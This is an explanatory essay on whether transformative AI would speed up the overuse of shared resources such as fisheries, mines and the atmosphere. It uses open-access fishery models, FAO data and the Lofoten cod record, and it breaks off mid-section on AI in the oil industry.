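# Would transformative AI worsen the mismanagement of shared resources?

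## The claim and the terms it uses

A shared resource, which economists call a common-pool resource, is one that is hard to keep people from using and where each user's take leaves less for the others. Fish stocks, aquifers and grazing land are the usual examples. The atmosphere is another, since people use up its capacity to absorb waste gases. People already use many shared resources faster than those resources renew, often because nobody sets or enforces a limit. Some writers on ecology and technology argue that advanced artificial intelligence would make this worse by giving people more power to extract resources without strengthening the weak rules on their use.

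Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, here mainly by speeding up research and production. The term covers AI that does exactly what its owners ask, as well as AI that is hostile or out of control.

Suppose twenty boats fish a bay that holds one stock of cod. The bay is a shared resource because it is difficult to keep other boats out, and any fish one crew catches is no longer available to the rest. The bay is also in a state of open access if anyone may fish there without an enforced limit. If the crews agree on a closed season and a quota for each boat, and pay someone to check the landings, open access ends but the bay is still a shared resource. Stewardship means keeping use at a level that preserves the resource's value for later users. In the bay, that roughly means landing no more cod each year than the stock replaces.

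Slow boats and expensive fuel can keep a fish stock healthy, as rules can. A bay under open access can stay full of cod for a century because fishing it heavily is unprofitable. Much of the worry about AI is that this accidental protection would be lost.

### Who argues it

The fullest version of the claim comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a podcast conversation between the host, Nate Hagens, a former college professor, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on catastrophic risks. They start from an economy that already ignores its side effects and ask what happens when it gets smarter. "Superorganism" is Hagens's name for the world economy, which he describes as organising itself around profit, consuming energy, materials and technology, and leaving decisions to a market that doesn't account for the damage. Early in the conversation,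 he compares AI to the turbo button in a video game.

Schmachtenberger explains the mechanism using mining as an example. Some deposits are not quite profitable to mine at current prices. If AI finds cheaper ways to mine, many of them become profitable. The economy grows, but so does the damage around the new mines, because neither the market nor the law makes the mining company pay for it. A company that paid the full cost of its copper would price itself out of the market, so no company can pay unless they all do. Schmachtenberger calls this kind of situation a multipolar trap, in which each party does what harms everyone because any party that abstains loses to those that don't.

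Schmachtenberger thinks AI differs from earlier tools in how widely it applies. A nuclear weapon does not make its owner better at bioengineering, but computation improves drones, chips, marketing and drug design, so AI makes everyone better at whatever they were already trying to do. He grants that people can use AI to improve batteries, breed crops that store more carbon and shorten supply chains, but he claims that under present incentives the harmful uses outpace the helpful ones.

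The conversation gives little indication of how large the effect would be. Hagens asks why climate researchers are not discussing AI as something that could bring carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level in 2023 was about 420, so this would take a rise of about 8 parts per million a year, roughly three times the recent rate. Neither man offers a calculation to support that figure. The mechanism in the mining story is sound, but they don't estimate how many deposits are just short of profitable.

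Hagens returned to the subject in February 2026, in a commentary on an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei pictures powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens asks what goals this country would serve. He argues that most of the harm in the modern world comes from bad incentives and captured institutions, and very little from a shortage of intelligence. He borrows an idea from Dennis Meadows, co-author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), that new tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them without changing those priorities. Amodei hopes for economic growth of 10 to 20% a year. Hagens says that output would then double every five to ten years, but the correct figure is about four to seven, which strengthens his case. He doubts that such growth is physically possible, and suspects that the geniuses would bring humanity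 to its limits faster.

If a lack of intelligence did not cause the harm, more intelligence may well fail to cure it, but it does not follow that more intelligence would make it worse. To conclude that, Hagens also needs the premise that people will keep using new capabilities mainly to produce and extract more. History supports this premise, but Hagens assumes it more than he argues for it.

In his opinion piece *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rainer Rehak (2024), a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, disputes the hope that AI will solve ecological problems through optimisation. An AI system can optimise city traffic, for example, for cars, bicycles, low emissions, short commutes or residents' health, but these aims conflict. Someone has to make the political choice among them before the system can start optimising, so expecting AI to make that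 choice is circular. Until societies choose differently, Rehak thinks, AI will perpetuate business as usual, and people will respond to its efficiency gains by using more.

In the bay, the same AI model could work out the catch that gives the most fish over the long run, the most profit, the most jobs or the most food for seabirds, but it could not settle which of these the twenty crews ought to want. The logic seems right to me, but the point matters more in some cases than in others. Where people disagree about the aim, as they do over city streets, Rehak has found the real obstacle. Many fisheries already have an agreed target and lack only the means to hold boats to it.

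Citing Rehak in support of Schmachtenberger is also awkward, because the amplification claim can hold only if AI is powerful. Rehak expects AI to play a very small part in any move to sustainability, and writes that it is "in no way" a general-purpose technology, a judgement that looks much weaker now than it did in 2024. If AI were that limited, it could not do much to increase extraction either.

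### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

The reasoning behind the claim is older than AI. In his 1968 essay in *Science*, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal gets nearly all of that animal's value, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. They all reason the same way and add animals, until the pasture fails.

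The same arithmetic works in the bay. Let one extra tonne of cod sell for 1 and cost $k$ to catch. Taking it now also reduces future catches by a total value $c$, which falls equally on all $N$ boats. A crew that looks only to its own interest takes the tonne whenever

$$1 - k > \frac{c}{N},$$

although the bay as a whole loses whenever $c > 1 - k$. Put $N = 20$ and $c = 2$, so that each boat bears 0.1 of the future loss. If the tonne costs 0.95 to catch, the crew would clear only 0.05 and leaves the fish alone. Now let better gear cut the cost to 0.6. The crew comes out 0.3 ahead, the other nineteen lose 1.9 between them, and the bay is 1.6 worse off. This is Schmachtenberger's mine moved to sea. Nobody became greedier and no rule changed; the fish merely became cheap enough to take.

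Hardin was writing about population growth, which he argued had no technical solution. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning limits that people accept on condition that everyone else is bound too. Many readers took away the cruder idea that a shared resource is doomed unless the state takes it over or it becomes private property.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that this is false. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she gathered cases of communities that had managed their own shared resources, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishing crews drew lots for named spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the best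 water. The rule was easy to enforce because crews could see whether anyone was out of place.

Hardin's pasture was in open access, whereas the villages Ostrom studied restricted who could use their shared resources. Hardin later conceded that he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom found that the long-lived arrangements in her cases tended to share several features, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. Her book also describes fisheries and groundwater basins where communities had not succeeded.

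Ostrom's enduring cases were small, with between 50 and 15,000 users. Fishers can watch one another from neighbouring boats, but nobody can monitor use of the atmosphere that way. Her users also had time to work out their rules. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), by Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern, lists moderate rates of change, including in technology, among the conditions that make shared resources easier to govern. Transformative AI would violate that condition. Ostrom therefore refutes the idea that shared resources must fail, but her evidence offers little reassurance about resources whose users suddenly acquire far better tools.

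### The present record

Fisheries offer the best count of how badly shared resources are already managed. According to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calls a stock overfished when its biomass is below 80% of the level that would support the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that people could take indefinitely. A stock can therefore be overfished and still be far from collapse. FAO's 2026 assessment found 62.4% of stocks in sustainable condition and 37.6% overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share is for 2023 and is down from 64.5% in 2021, as Ozturhan (2026) reports in *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries*. The long-run trend is also down, but MSC (2026), which certifies fisheries and has an interest in the matter,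 points out that FAO now uses a new method that covers more stocks, so comparisons with older assessments are rough.

Sustainable stocks make up a larger share when weighted by catch, supplying 72.6% of the landings that FAO assessed. FAO says this is because the large, productive stocks are better managed than the low-value ones. Its fisheries chief, Manuel Barange, told Mongabay that illegal fishing gets too much of the blame and that the biggest problem is insufficient management.

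The differences between regions support his view. Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial* reports that, in FAO's 2025 review, more than 85% of stocks were in sustainable condition off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic, while more than half were overfished along the coast of northwest Africa. Iiyama, summarising the same review, writes that 87.0% of tuna and tuna-like stocks were sustainable in 2021 and supplied 99.3% of landings. Iiyama credits the management plans that fishing countries carry out through regional organisations.

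Schmachtenberger argues that a government can protect its national forests because it has the force to stop loggers, but that nobody has such force between countries, and each country fears that the others will cheat. This is plausible as a general tendency. However, tuna, which cross borders, and Antarctic stocks are in fairly good shape under international management, while stocks off northwest Africa are in poor shape even though coastal states there have the legal power to set limits. Money and administrative capacity seem to matter at least as much as whether a stock crosses borders.

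The world's capture fisheries have caught between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to WAM's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), even though boats and fish-finding equipment improved a good deal over that period. FAO attributes the plateau partly to ecological limits and partly to good management of some stocks, but the total catch alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Overfishing is also only one way to ruin a fishery. According to FAO figures in Ozturhan, habitat destruction is the main threat in 284 of the 529 river and lake basins important for inland fishing, and pollution is the main threat in 144. Dams, drained wetlands and farm runoff cause this damage, which even a perfect catch quota would not prevent.

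The planetary-boundaries framework, in which scientists set limits for nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, is the closest thing to a stocktaking of the whole planet. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine limits, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists climate change, loss of biosphere integrity, disrupted nutrient flows and novel substances such as synthetic chemicals in the high-risk zone, while land use, freshwater and ocean acidification are past their limits by less. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*, all seven are at their highest recorded overshoot, and only ozone depletion and airborne particles have improved over the past decade. Ozone depletion is the process for which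 governments have a binding and widely observed treaty, although Down To Earth notes that the recovery has slowed.

A boundary marks where scientists judge that risk begins to climb, so crossing seven of them does not mean that seven systems have collapsed. Still, fisheries have a mixed record, with success wherever someone manages them seriously, but the large sinks for waste, above all the atmosphere, look much more like Hardin's pasture.

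### Three meanings of "amplify"

People who say that AI would amplify these failures can mean at least three things. Suppose that, with present gear and no rules, the cod in the bay will decline over thirty years to 30% of their natural abundance and then hold steady, because fishing a stock that sparse is no longer profitable.

- *The same damage sooner.* Better gear brings the stock to the same 30% in ten years.
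- *More damage in total.* Fishing now pays even when cod are scarce, so the stock falls to 10%. Or the boats can now reach a second bay that was too far away before, and run that one down as well.
- *Damage past recovery.* So few adult fish remain that the stock does not rebuild even after every boat has stopped.

Faster decline, greater total damage and irreversible damage each need their own evidence. A faster decline shows up in extraction rates. Showing greater total damage requires knowing where the decline stops, which depends on costs, prices and substitutes. Whether damage is irreversible depends on biology or physics, since some stocks recover from very low numbers and others do not.

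The proponents switch between all three. When Hagens speaks of a more direct path to the same cliff, he means the same damage sooner. Schmachtenberger gives the example of mines that nobody would have dug without AI, which is more damage in total. He also speaks of tipping points, meaning damage past recovery, but the mining example is not evidence for that.

But faster depletion can lead to the more serious kinds of harm. If the crews take fifteen years to agree on a quota, the stock will be halfway down by then with the old gear, but with the new gear it will have hit bottom five years earlier. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long institutions really take to act.

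The amplification claim is about AI that people direct, whereas the better-known fear is that an AI might seize resources for its own ends. Schmachtenberger separates the two. He counts an autonomous AI that took the Earth's matter to pursue its own goals as one more catastrophic risk, and he calls AI that serves companies, armies and governments an "accelerant" of existing risks. In the bay example, the same twenty owners still give the orders, but they have better boats. A catch limit that worked would prevent the harm even if nobody had solved the problem of controlling AI, while perfectly obedient AI would not prevent it.

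### The argument in four steps

Put together from its various sources, the case runs as follows. Each step has a standard reply.

1. *Many shared resources lack effective rules.* Critics answer that many others have them, including some of the largest and most valuable fisheries, so failure is common without being the normal state of things.
2. *AI raises the power to extract.* The usual objection is that ships, fuel, machinery and permits hold extraction back more than any want of knowledge does, and cheap intelligence supplies none of these directly.
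3. *Better technology without effective rules depletes the resource.* Economists reply that technology also saves materials and produces substitutes, so that demand for the resource may fall before the resource does.
4. *Rules will not catch up in time.* Against this, optimists hold that institutions adapt once the damage is plain, and that AI can itself make monitoring, enforcement and agreement cheaper.

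All four steps have to be true of the same resource. If rules are missing off northwest Africa while AI improves the fleets of countries that manage their waters well, the claim holds only if those fleets, or the demand behind them, reach the unprotected stocks. Global trade makes that fairly likely for fish, but someone making the claim about a village aquifer would have to show a similar link.

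"In time" also needs a deadline, which depends on how quickly the resource recovers. Late rules are effectively no better than having none if a fish stock doesn't rebuild quickly, but if it does, the delay means only some years of poor catches.

Better technology does not always deplete a shared resource, although people often shorten the third step to say that it does. If the twenty crews have a quota and keep to it, better gear lets them land the same cod with less fuel and fewer days at sea, and the stock is no worse off. Without a quota, how far the cod decline depends on how fast they breed, what they sell for and how much an hour of fishing brings in.

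## What better harvesting technology does to a resource without rules

Economists have a standard model of a bay that anyone may fish. Squires (2009), in *Opportunities in Social Science Research*, traces it to a 1954 article by H. Scott Gordon and, before that, to basic ideas Jens Warming published in 1911. The model has one stock of fish, one kind of boat and no rules, which makes it easy to see the effect of better boats.

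### The model

Let $s$ be the weight of cod in the bay and $K$ the weight it would hold if nobody fished. Each year the stock adds

$$rs\left(1-\frac{s}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock with plenty of food. The stock adds little when $s$ is near zero, because few fish are breeding, and little when $s$ is near $K$, because the fish are crowded. It adds most at half of $K$, where the yearly growth is $0.25rK$. That is the maximum sustainable yield.

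Now send out $L$ boats, each of which catches a fraction $a$ of the stock in a year. Economists call $L$ effort, and $a$ is harvesting productivity, meaning how much one unit of effort takes from a stock of a given size. Sonar, stronger nets and better forecasts all raise $a$. The yearly catch is $aLs$, so the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=rs\left(1-\frac{s}{K}\right)-aLs.$$

If fish sell at a price $p$, one boat takes in $pas$ a year. Let $w$ be what the same crew and boat could earn elsewhere, which economists call the outside wage. The difference, $pas-w$, is the resource rent. While it is positive, new boats join, since nobody can keep them out. While it is negative, boats leave. The fleet stops changing only when the rent is zero:

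$$pas=w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{w}{pa}.$$

In this simple model, the stock ends up at the same level whatever its breeding rate $r$, though a faster-breeding stock supports more boats and recovers sooner. Setting the catch equal to the stock's growth gives the fleet size, $L=(r/a)(1-s/K)$.

### Three doublings

The table starts with the twenty boats fishing a stock of $0.8K$, then doubles harvesting productivity three times with $p$ and $w$ fixed. The last column shows how many boats the crews would need if an enforced catch limit of $0.16rK$ had kept the stock at $0.8K$ from the start.

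| Harvesting productivity | Stock under open access | Yearly catch | Boats | Boats under the catch limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.8K | 0.16rK | 20 | 20 |
| 2× | 0.4K | 0.24rK | 30 | 10 |
| 4× | 0.2K | 0.16rK | 20 | 5 |
| 8× | 0.1K | 0.09rK | about 11 | 2 or 3 |

The first doubling looks like progress, since the catch rises by half. After the second, the bay is back to twenty boats landing $0.16rK$, and every crew earns what it earned at the start. Three quarters of the cod are gone, but someone who compared only landings, boats and incomes with their starting levels would not notice.

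Catch per boat, which managers often use to judge how many fish are left, would not reveal the loss either. It equals $as$, which at rest is always $w/p$, so it is the same in all four rows. Squires and Vestergaard (2015) explain that biologists need to remove the effect of better gear from their estimates of the stock, while economists need to remove the effect of the stock from their estimates of productivity.

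The crews gain nothing lasting from the better gear. If the fleet had stayed at twenty boats after the first doubling, the stock would have settled at $0.6K$ and each crew would have earned one and a half times the outside wage. The total catch would have been $0.24rK$, the same as with the ten extra boats that open access lets in.

Three doublings take about 70 years if productivity grows by 3% a year and about 8 years if it grows by 30%. Transformative AI could make $a$ rise faster, which would bring the same damage sooner, and could also make it rise further, which would bring more damage in total.

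### Why the fleet overshoots

The stocks in the table are resting points, which a real stock takes time to reach. Just after the first doubling, the bay still holds $0.8K$. The twenty boats now catch $0.32rK$ a year, twice what the stock adds, and each takes in twice the outside wage. Newcomers keep arriving as long as the stock is above $0.4K$. By the time it falls that far, the fleet may be well past the thirty boats that the bay can support, and owners can't always sell unprofitable boats, so the stock keeps falling. Crews lose money and boats wear out, which lets the cod recover, and the profits then draw boats in again.

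Fissel and Gilbert (2010), in *Exogenous Productivity Shocks and Capital Investment in Common-pool Resources*, worked out when these swings occur. Their fleet grows in proportion to current profit. If $\eta$ is the number of boats that join each year per unit of rent, the stock and the fleet spiral towards their resting point, instead of moving straight to it, once

$$a^3>\frac{r^2w}{4\eta p^2K^2}.$$

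A thin stock rebounds slowly and efficient boats deplete it quickly, so more productive gear makes swings in the fleet and stock die out more slowly. With the values in Fissel and Gilbert's simulations, the swings begin when technology is only about 10% better than at the start. After a small jump in technology, the simulated fishery settled smoothly, but after a large one, profits, fleet and stock fluctuated for about thirty years. The reason for the swings is general, but their length depends on the values chosen for the simulations.

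In Fissel and Gilbert's model, boat owners who expect better gear enter the fishery earlier, and the stock settles at an even lower level, although each new advance then has a milder effect. Crews in a poor, open-access fishery have little reason to pay for research, but they can still get better technology by using what other industries invent. Fissel and Gilbert cite the Norwegian winter herring fleet, which adopted a series of new technologies between 1937 and 1971 while the stock headed towards collapse.

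Lag can help if rules arrive in time. Suppose productivity rises eightfold in eight years and the crews agree on a quota in the eighth. The bay will probably still hold more than $0.1K$, because the boats will not have had time to fish it down to that level. But the crews will then have overcapacity, meaning more harvesting power than the bay can sustain, and many owners will have debts to repay from their catch.

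Overshoot can also do permanent damage. Squires credits the economist Vernon Smith with pointing out, in the late 1960s, that a fleet could wipe out a stock before reaching an equilibrium at which some fish would have survived. This can't happen under the growth curve above, where even a tiny stock recovers. But some real species need a minimum number of spawners, and for them a sudden jump in technology is more dangerous than the same improvement spread over a century.

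### The same technology with an enforced limit

If the crews hold the catch at $0.16rK$, better gear only lowers their costs. After three doublings, they spend an eighth as much to land the same catch, and seven eighths of their revenue is rent.

Limiting the number of boats works less well. With twenty licences and no catch limit, the stock settles at $0.6K$ after the first doubling, clearly better than the $0.4K$ under open access. After the second doubling it settles at $0.2K$, the same as under open access. To keep the same control, managers would have to cut the number of licences, or the days each boat may fish, as fast as $a$ rises.

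Some decline in the stock makes sense even with perfect control. A single owner of the bay who wanted the highest yearly rent would keep the stock halfway between the open-access level and $K$. That level falls from $0.9K$ to $0.55K$ over three doublings, because a dense stock saves less money when fish are easy to catch. Squires and Vestergaard (2013), in *Technical Change and The Commons*, add technical change to the general rule for the best stock to keep. They find that managers who ignore it leave too many fish in the water, build up too much equipment and lose sizeable rents. They also find that technical change makes the commons problem worse. The bay shows how both can be true. Better gear lowers the best stock to keep, but it also raises the owner's rent about twentyfold over the three doublings, from $0.01prK$ a year to about $0.20prK$, and open access wastes all of that rent.

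The temptation to cheat also grows. When the stock is at $0.8K$, an extra tonne of cod initially costs as much to catch as it sells for, so nobody gains by exceeding the limit. After three doublings, a crew that lands an illegal tonne keeps seven eighths of the price as profit. A limit that was once easy to enforce may now need inspectors.

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, modeled this contest in the world's fisheries. In each part of the ocean, profit and an official target pull fishing effort in opposite directions. Profit has a weight of $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the strength of enforcement, and the target has a weight of $1 - e^{-S}$. They assumed strong warming and let fishing power grow by 5% a year through the century, adjusting the effort target each year to account for the better gear.

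With no regulation ($S=0$), the world catch fell by 60% from its peak by mid-century. With strong regulation ($S=10$), it levelled off at about 150 million tonnes. With weak regulation ($S=3$), it stayed close to that level until mid-century but fell to about 50 million tonnes by 2100, when less than 3% of the original weight of fish was left. Profits and landings had held up for decades while the stock shrank. Even with strong regulation, the stock started to shrink in the final decades.

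When Scherrer and Galbraith froze technology at its 2020 level, strong and weak regulation gave nearly the same result, and even open access did far less harm. In their model, most of the danger in weak rules comes from technology that keeps improving while the rules stay the same. They call this a Red Queen race, after the biological idea that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place against its competitors. $S$ has no direct counterpart in the world, so nobody can look up whether a given country is a 3 or a 10. They compare the model with only one real case, Alaska, where managers have kept fishing pressure at about 30% of the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield since the late 1980s, though the boats surely improved. The model reproduces that record only when $S$ is near 10.

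With somewhat weaker enforcement, the world catch in the same model stays flat for a time before it falls. The flat catch that FAO has recorded since the late 1980s is therefore compatible with either good management or management that is slowly failing.

Statistical work supports the idea that limiting access protects fish stocks. *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* uses more than 50 years of data from 170 national fishing zones and 800 species. Countries don't adopt property rights in fish at random, so the study compares changes over time in zones with and without them, and uses a second method meant to isolate their effect. By both methods, property rights made stocks less likely to collapse, though the effect varied by country and species.

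### How fast fishing power grows

Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the Sea Around Us project at the University of British Columbia, reviewed more than 50 studies of how much more a vessel can catch as its equipment improves. They found an average increase of 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years, pressuring stocks*. At that rate, ten boats have the fishing power of twenty after about 35 years and of forty after 70. In an account from UBC, Pauly complains that most scientists who propose policies count the boats and ignore what each boat can do.

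Scherrer and Galbraith report estimates of 2 to 8% a year for different fisheries and periods. They think most of these are too low because each covers only some of the improvements. A study of sonar, for instance, would not count the gains from better engines. Their own figure of 5% is the rate at which their model best reproduces the history of the world catch. But the model holds prices and costs fixed, so the 5% could also include some effect of higher fish prices or cheaper fuel.

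Three doublings of productivity take about 105 years at 2% annual growth, about 43 at 5%, and about 27 at 8%. The 30% rate in the worked example is almost four times the top of the measured range. Nobody has observed a fishery where productivity grew that fast for a decade, so the 8-year figure assumes a growth rate that may not occur.

Fleets have grown as well as improved. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the number of vessels, their engine power and the time they spend fishing. Fishing capacity and effort have more than doubled since 1950 everywhere except in the most industrialised regions. Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019) reports that between 2000 and 2015 the catch per unit of effort rose somewhat in Europe and North America but fell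 sharply in Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and Latin America. Rousseau attributes the fall to those fleets expanding much faster than the stocks could support.

In the model, catch per boat is constant once the fishery reaches equilibrium. A sharp fall therefore suggests that fleets have overshot that equilibrium, or that lower fishing costs or higher fish prices let crews cover their costs with a smaller catch. Better gear also hides part of any decline in the stock, so fish stocks in those regions have probably fallen by more than catch per boat has.

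Fishing power keeps rising partly because knowledge spreads. If one crew learns where the cod gather in March, others can follow it and learn the same thing with almost no effort. Squires and Vestergaard (2018), in *Rethinking the commons problem*, argue that this creates a second market failure on top of open access. In most industries, people worry that such spillovers lead to too little invention, because the inventor can't keep the gains. In an open-access fishery, shared knowledge also speeds up depletion, and crews improve faster as more of it accumulates. Squires and Vestergaard conclude that market solutions such as tradable quotas are not enough and that governments also need a technology policy.

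They add that the standard model's resting points may not exist. As long as $a$ grows, $w/(pa)$ falls, so the stock has no fixed level to settle at. Fissel and Gilbert conclude that with unbounded technical progress and no rules, both the cost of fishing and the stock fall to almost nothing. This conclusion assumes that $p$ and $w$ stay constant, but in Norway they changed over 130 years.

### A hundred and thirty years at Lofoten

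Every winter, cod from the Barents Sea gather to spawn around the Lofoten islands in northern Norway. *Technological change and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires, 2008) uses the government's annual reports to track catches, boats and crews there from 1860 to 1988. An 1857 law opened the grounds to everyone, and the authorities set no limit on the total catch until 1989. Over that period, the fleet moved from small open boats to decked sailing boats, then adopted engines, synthetic nets and machines that work the hand lines.

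Despite this, a fisherman in the early 1960s caught little more than one a century earlier. The catch per man almost trebled, but only after the mid-1960s. Hannesson and colleagues wanted to know whether the technology or the fish stock had limited catches, so they calculated total factor productivity, which here means how much a given number of men and boats would catch from a stock of a given size. This is close to $a$ in the model. They had estimates of the spawning stock from 1900 onwards.

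Total factor productivity grew faster than the catch per man for every type of gear. For long lines, productivity grew 2.3% a year and the catch per man 1.7%. The figures were 2.1% and 1.8% for gill nets, and 1.6% and 1.5% for hand lines. The gap was widest for the Danish seine, a net that crews began to use at Lofoten in 1959. Its figures were 2.2% and 1.1%, over three decades in which the spawning stock fell by about half. Hannesson and colleagues conclude that the decline of the stock cancelled part of the technical progress, and that open access was the most likely reason.

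Except for the Danish seine, the gaps are modest. Most of the gain from better gear eventually reached the fishermen. Hannesson and colleagues point out that crews per boat shrank for gill nets and hand lines, which raised the catch per man and so hid some of the harm. A bigger difficulty is that offshore fleets were fishing the same cod, catching the young fish before they could come to spawn. Until the early 1930s, Lofoten in some years took almost half of the whole catch from this stock, but after 1950 it seldom took more than 10%. The later decline is therefore better evidence about open access in the Barents Sea than about crowding at Lofoten, and there is no similar stock under a catch limit to compare it with.

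The records also support the assumption that good earnings attract boats, though the effect is weak. When the catch per man rose by 10% in one season, the number of boats rose by about 1.8% in the next, and this response explains little of the yearly variation in fleet size. Banzhaf and Liu tested the tragedy-of-the-commons model on other data from Norwegian fishers and rejected it both before and after reforms strengthened property rights, but more often after. A worse fit is understandable once a fishery has rules, but the model's failure before the reforms is a reason not to take its exact numbers too seriously.

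One of the Lofoten estimates points to a larger effect than in the worked example. The model assumes that half as many fish means half the catch for each boat. At Lofoten the catch fell less than that, because spawning cod crowd together and stay easy to find. Hannesson and colleagues estimate that the catch varies with $s^b$, where $b$ lies between about 0.4 and 0.7 for most types of gear. The resting point then becomes

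$$s=\left(\frac{w}{pa}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Scarcity does little to protect fish that gather in dense schools. With $b=0.5$, one doubling of $a$ cuts the stock to a quarter instead of a half, so the cod in the bay would fall from $0.8K$ to $0.2K$ at the first step.

### When earnings rise elsewhere

The most serious objection to this argument is that the stock rests at $w/(pa)$, so $a$ matters only in relation to $w$ and $p$. If AI makes a deckhand eight times as productive at sea and also raises what he could earn ashore eightfold, the two changes cancel. The higher earnings ashore keep the cod at $0.8K$ without a catch limit, and two or three boats can catch what twenty caught before.

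Rising outside earnings slow the stock's decline even if they grow more slowly than harvesting productivity. If productivity grows by 30% a year and outside earnings by 20%, the stock takes about 26 years to fall from $0.8K$ to $0.1K$, instead of 8.

The Lofoten fishery gives the objection some support. The number of men and boats there dropped steeply from the early 1950s, when Norway reached full employment, even as the gear improved. In the 1920s, people had turned to the fishery as a last resort because jobs were scarce and the United States had restricted immigration. The number of boats with hand lines, the cheapest gear, rose from a few hundred in 1920 to over 5,000 in the early 1930s.

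The real price of Lofoten cod was about eight times as high in 1988 as in 1860, partly because of subsidies and a law that let fishermen control the first sale of their catch. Hannesson and colleagues suggest that higher prices kept more people in the fishery than was warranted. If AI makes people richer and they spend some of the money on wild fish, $p$ rises too, and earnings outside fishing then have to keep pace with the combined rise in $p$ and $a$.

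The objection also assumes that people do the fishing. None of these studies models a fishery without crews, so here we can only reason from the formula. Much of $w$ for a crewed boat is the wage the crew could earn ashore, whereas $w$ for an autonomous boat is the cost of building, powering and maintaining the machine, which hardly depends on wages ashore.

Suppose the crew makes up 60% of the cost of a boat's year and the boat and equipment 40%, roughly the split at Lofoten around 1960, excluding fishing gear. Suppose also that AI doubles both harvesting productivity and wages ashore. If people still crew the boats and the equipment costs the same as before, $w$ rises by 60% and the stock settles at $0.64K$, not far below where it began. If machines do the crew's work for half of what the crew used to cost, $w$ falls by 30% and the stock settles at $0.28K$, because higher wages ashore no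 longer draw anyone away from fishing.

Part of the objection still holds, because machines have other uses too. The owner of an autonomous boat could instead invest in a factory or a data centre, which might pay extremely well during an AI boom. While machines are scarce, high returns elsewhere would keep them off the water, just as high wages keep people off it. But firms can build machines much faster than a country can raise more workers, and competition then pushes the price of a machine down towards the cost of making it. AI that speeds up production would lower that cost. High returns elsewhere would keep protecting the resource only where factors such as energy, materials or permits kept machines expensive.

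Whether people keep fishing depends on their own alternatives. AI could take over jobs ashore and send workers back to fishing, as hard times did at Lofoten in the 1920s. Or it could raise wages in Norway and leave them unchanged in Senegal, while cheap fish-finding equipment reaches both countries. Crews off northwest Africa, where overfishing is already common, would then have a higher $a$ and the same $w$.

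## How far AI raises the capacity to extract

In the bay, depletion depends on how fast harvesting productivity rises and whether earnings elsewhere keep up. Fishing fleets have raised their productivity by roughly 2 to 8% a year without AI. AI could add a few percentage points to that rate, as sonar and synthetic nets did, or it could multiply it. Current uses of AI in oil, mining and fishing support only the smaller effect. The case for the larger effect comes from models of an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

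### AI in oil fields, mines and tuna fishing

Companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and mapping the layers of rock from the echoes. Specialists used to mark faults and possible oil traps by hand, and machine-learning programs now do part of that work. After finding a field, engineers simulate how oil, gas and water move through the rock to help them decide where to drill and how fast to pump. A detailed simulation takes a long time to run, so some engineers train a neural network to imitate it and use the faster copy to compare many more well layouts. Other programs help steer the drill and warn when equipment is about to fail.

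The oil industry had plenty of computing power long before the present AI boom. The International Energy Agency's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* reports that oil and gas companies operated 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024. Their total computing capacity grew by almost 70% a year, or a few hundred thousand times over the 24 years, while world oil production rose by about 30%. Weak demand and producers' quotas also held production down, so this is not a clean test, but a lack of computing power can hardly have been the main limit on how much oil companies extracted.

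Technology can still open up deposits that were out of reach. The IEA reports that unconventional oil and gas, such as shale, grew from 10% of world oil and gas supply in 2010 to 25% in 2024 because of better technology and lower costs. This is Schmachtenberger's mining example on a large scale, since geologists had known about much of the shale for decades. But the decisive advances were in horizontal drilling and fracturing rock, and computing only helped with them.

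Most of the impressive figures for AI come from the companies that use it. S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects* covers a 2025 OPEC seminar where oil executives showed off their use of AI, and reports that it was already taking weeks off exploration and saving billions of dollars. The head of Kuwait's state oil company credits AI with major discoveries through better placement of wells, and expects one well to unlock reserves equal to three years of the country's production, according to Energy Digital's *Energy Firms Embrace AI for Exploration Efficiency*. Nobody knows what the same geologists would have found without AI. The IEA finds the benefits hard to quantify for the whole sector, and in a later survey it attributed slow adoption to poor digital skills and fragmented data, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based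 climate solutions*.

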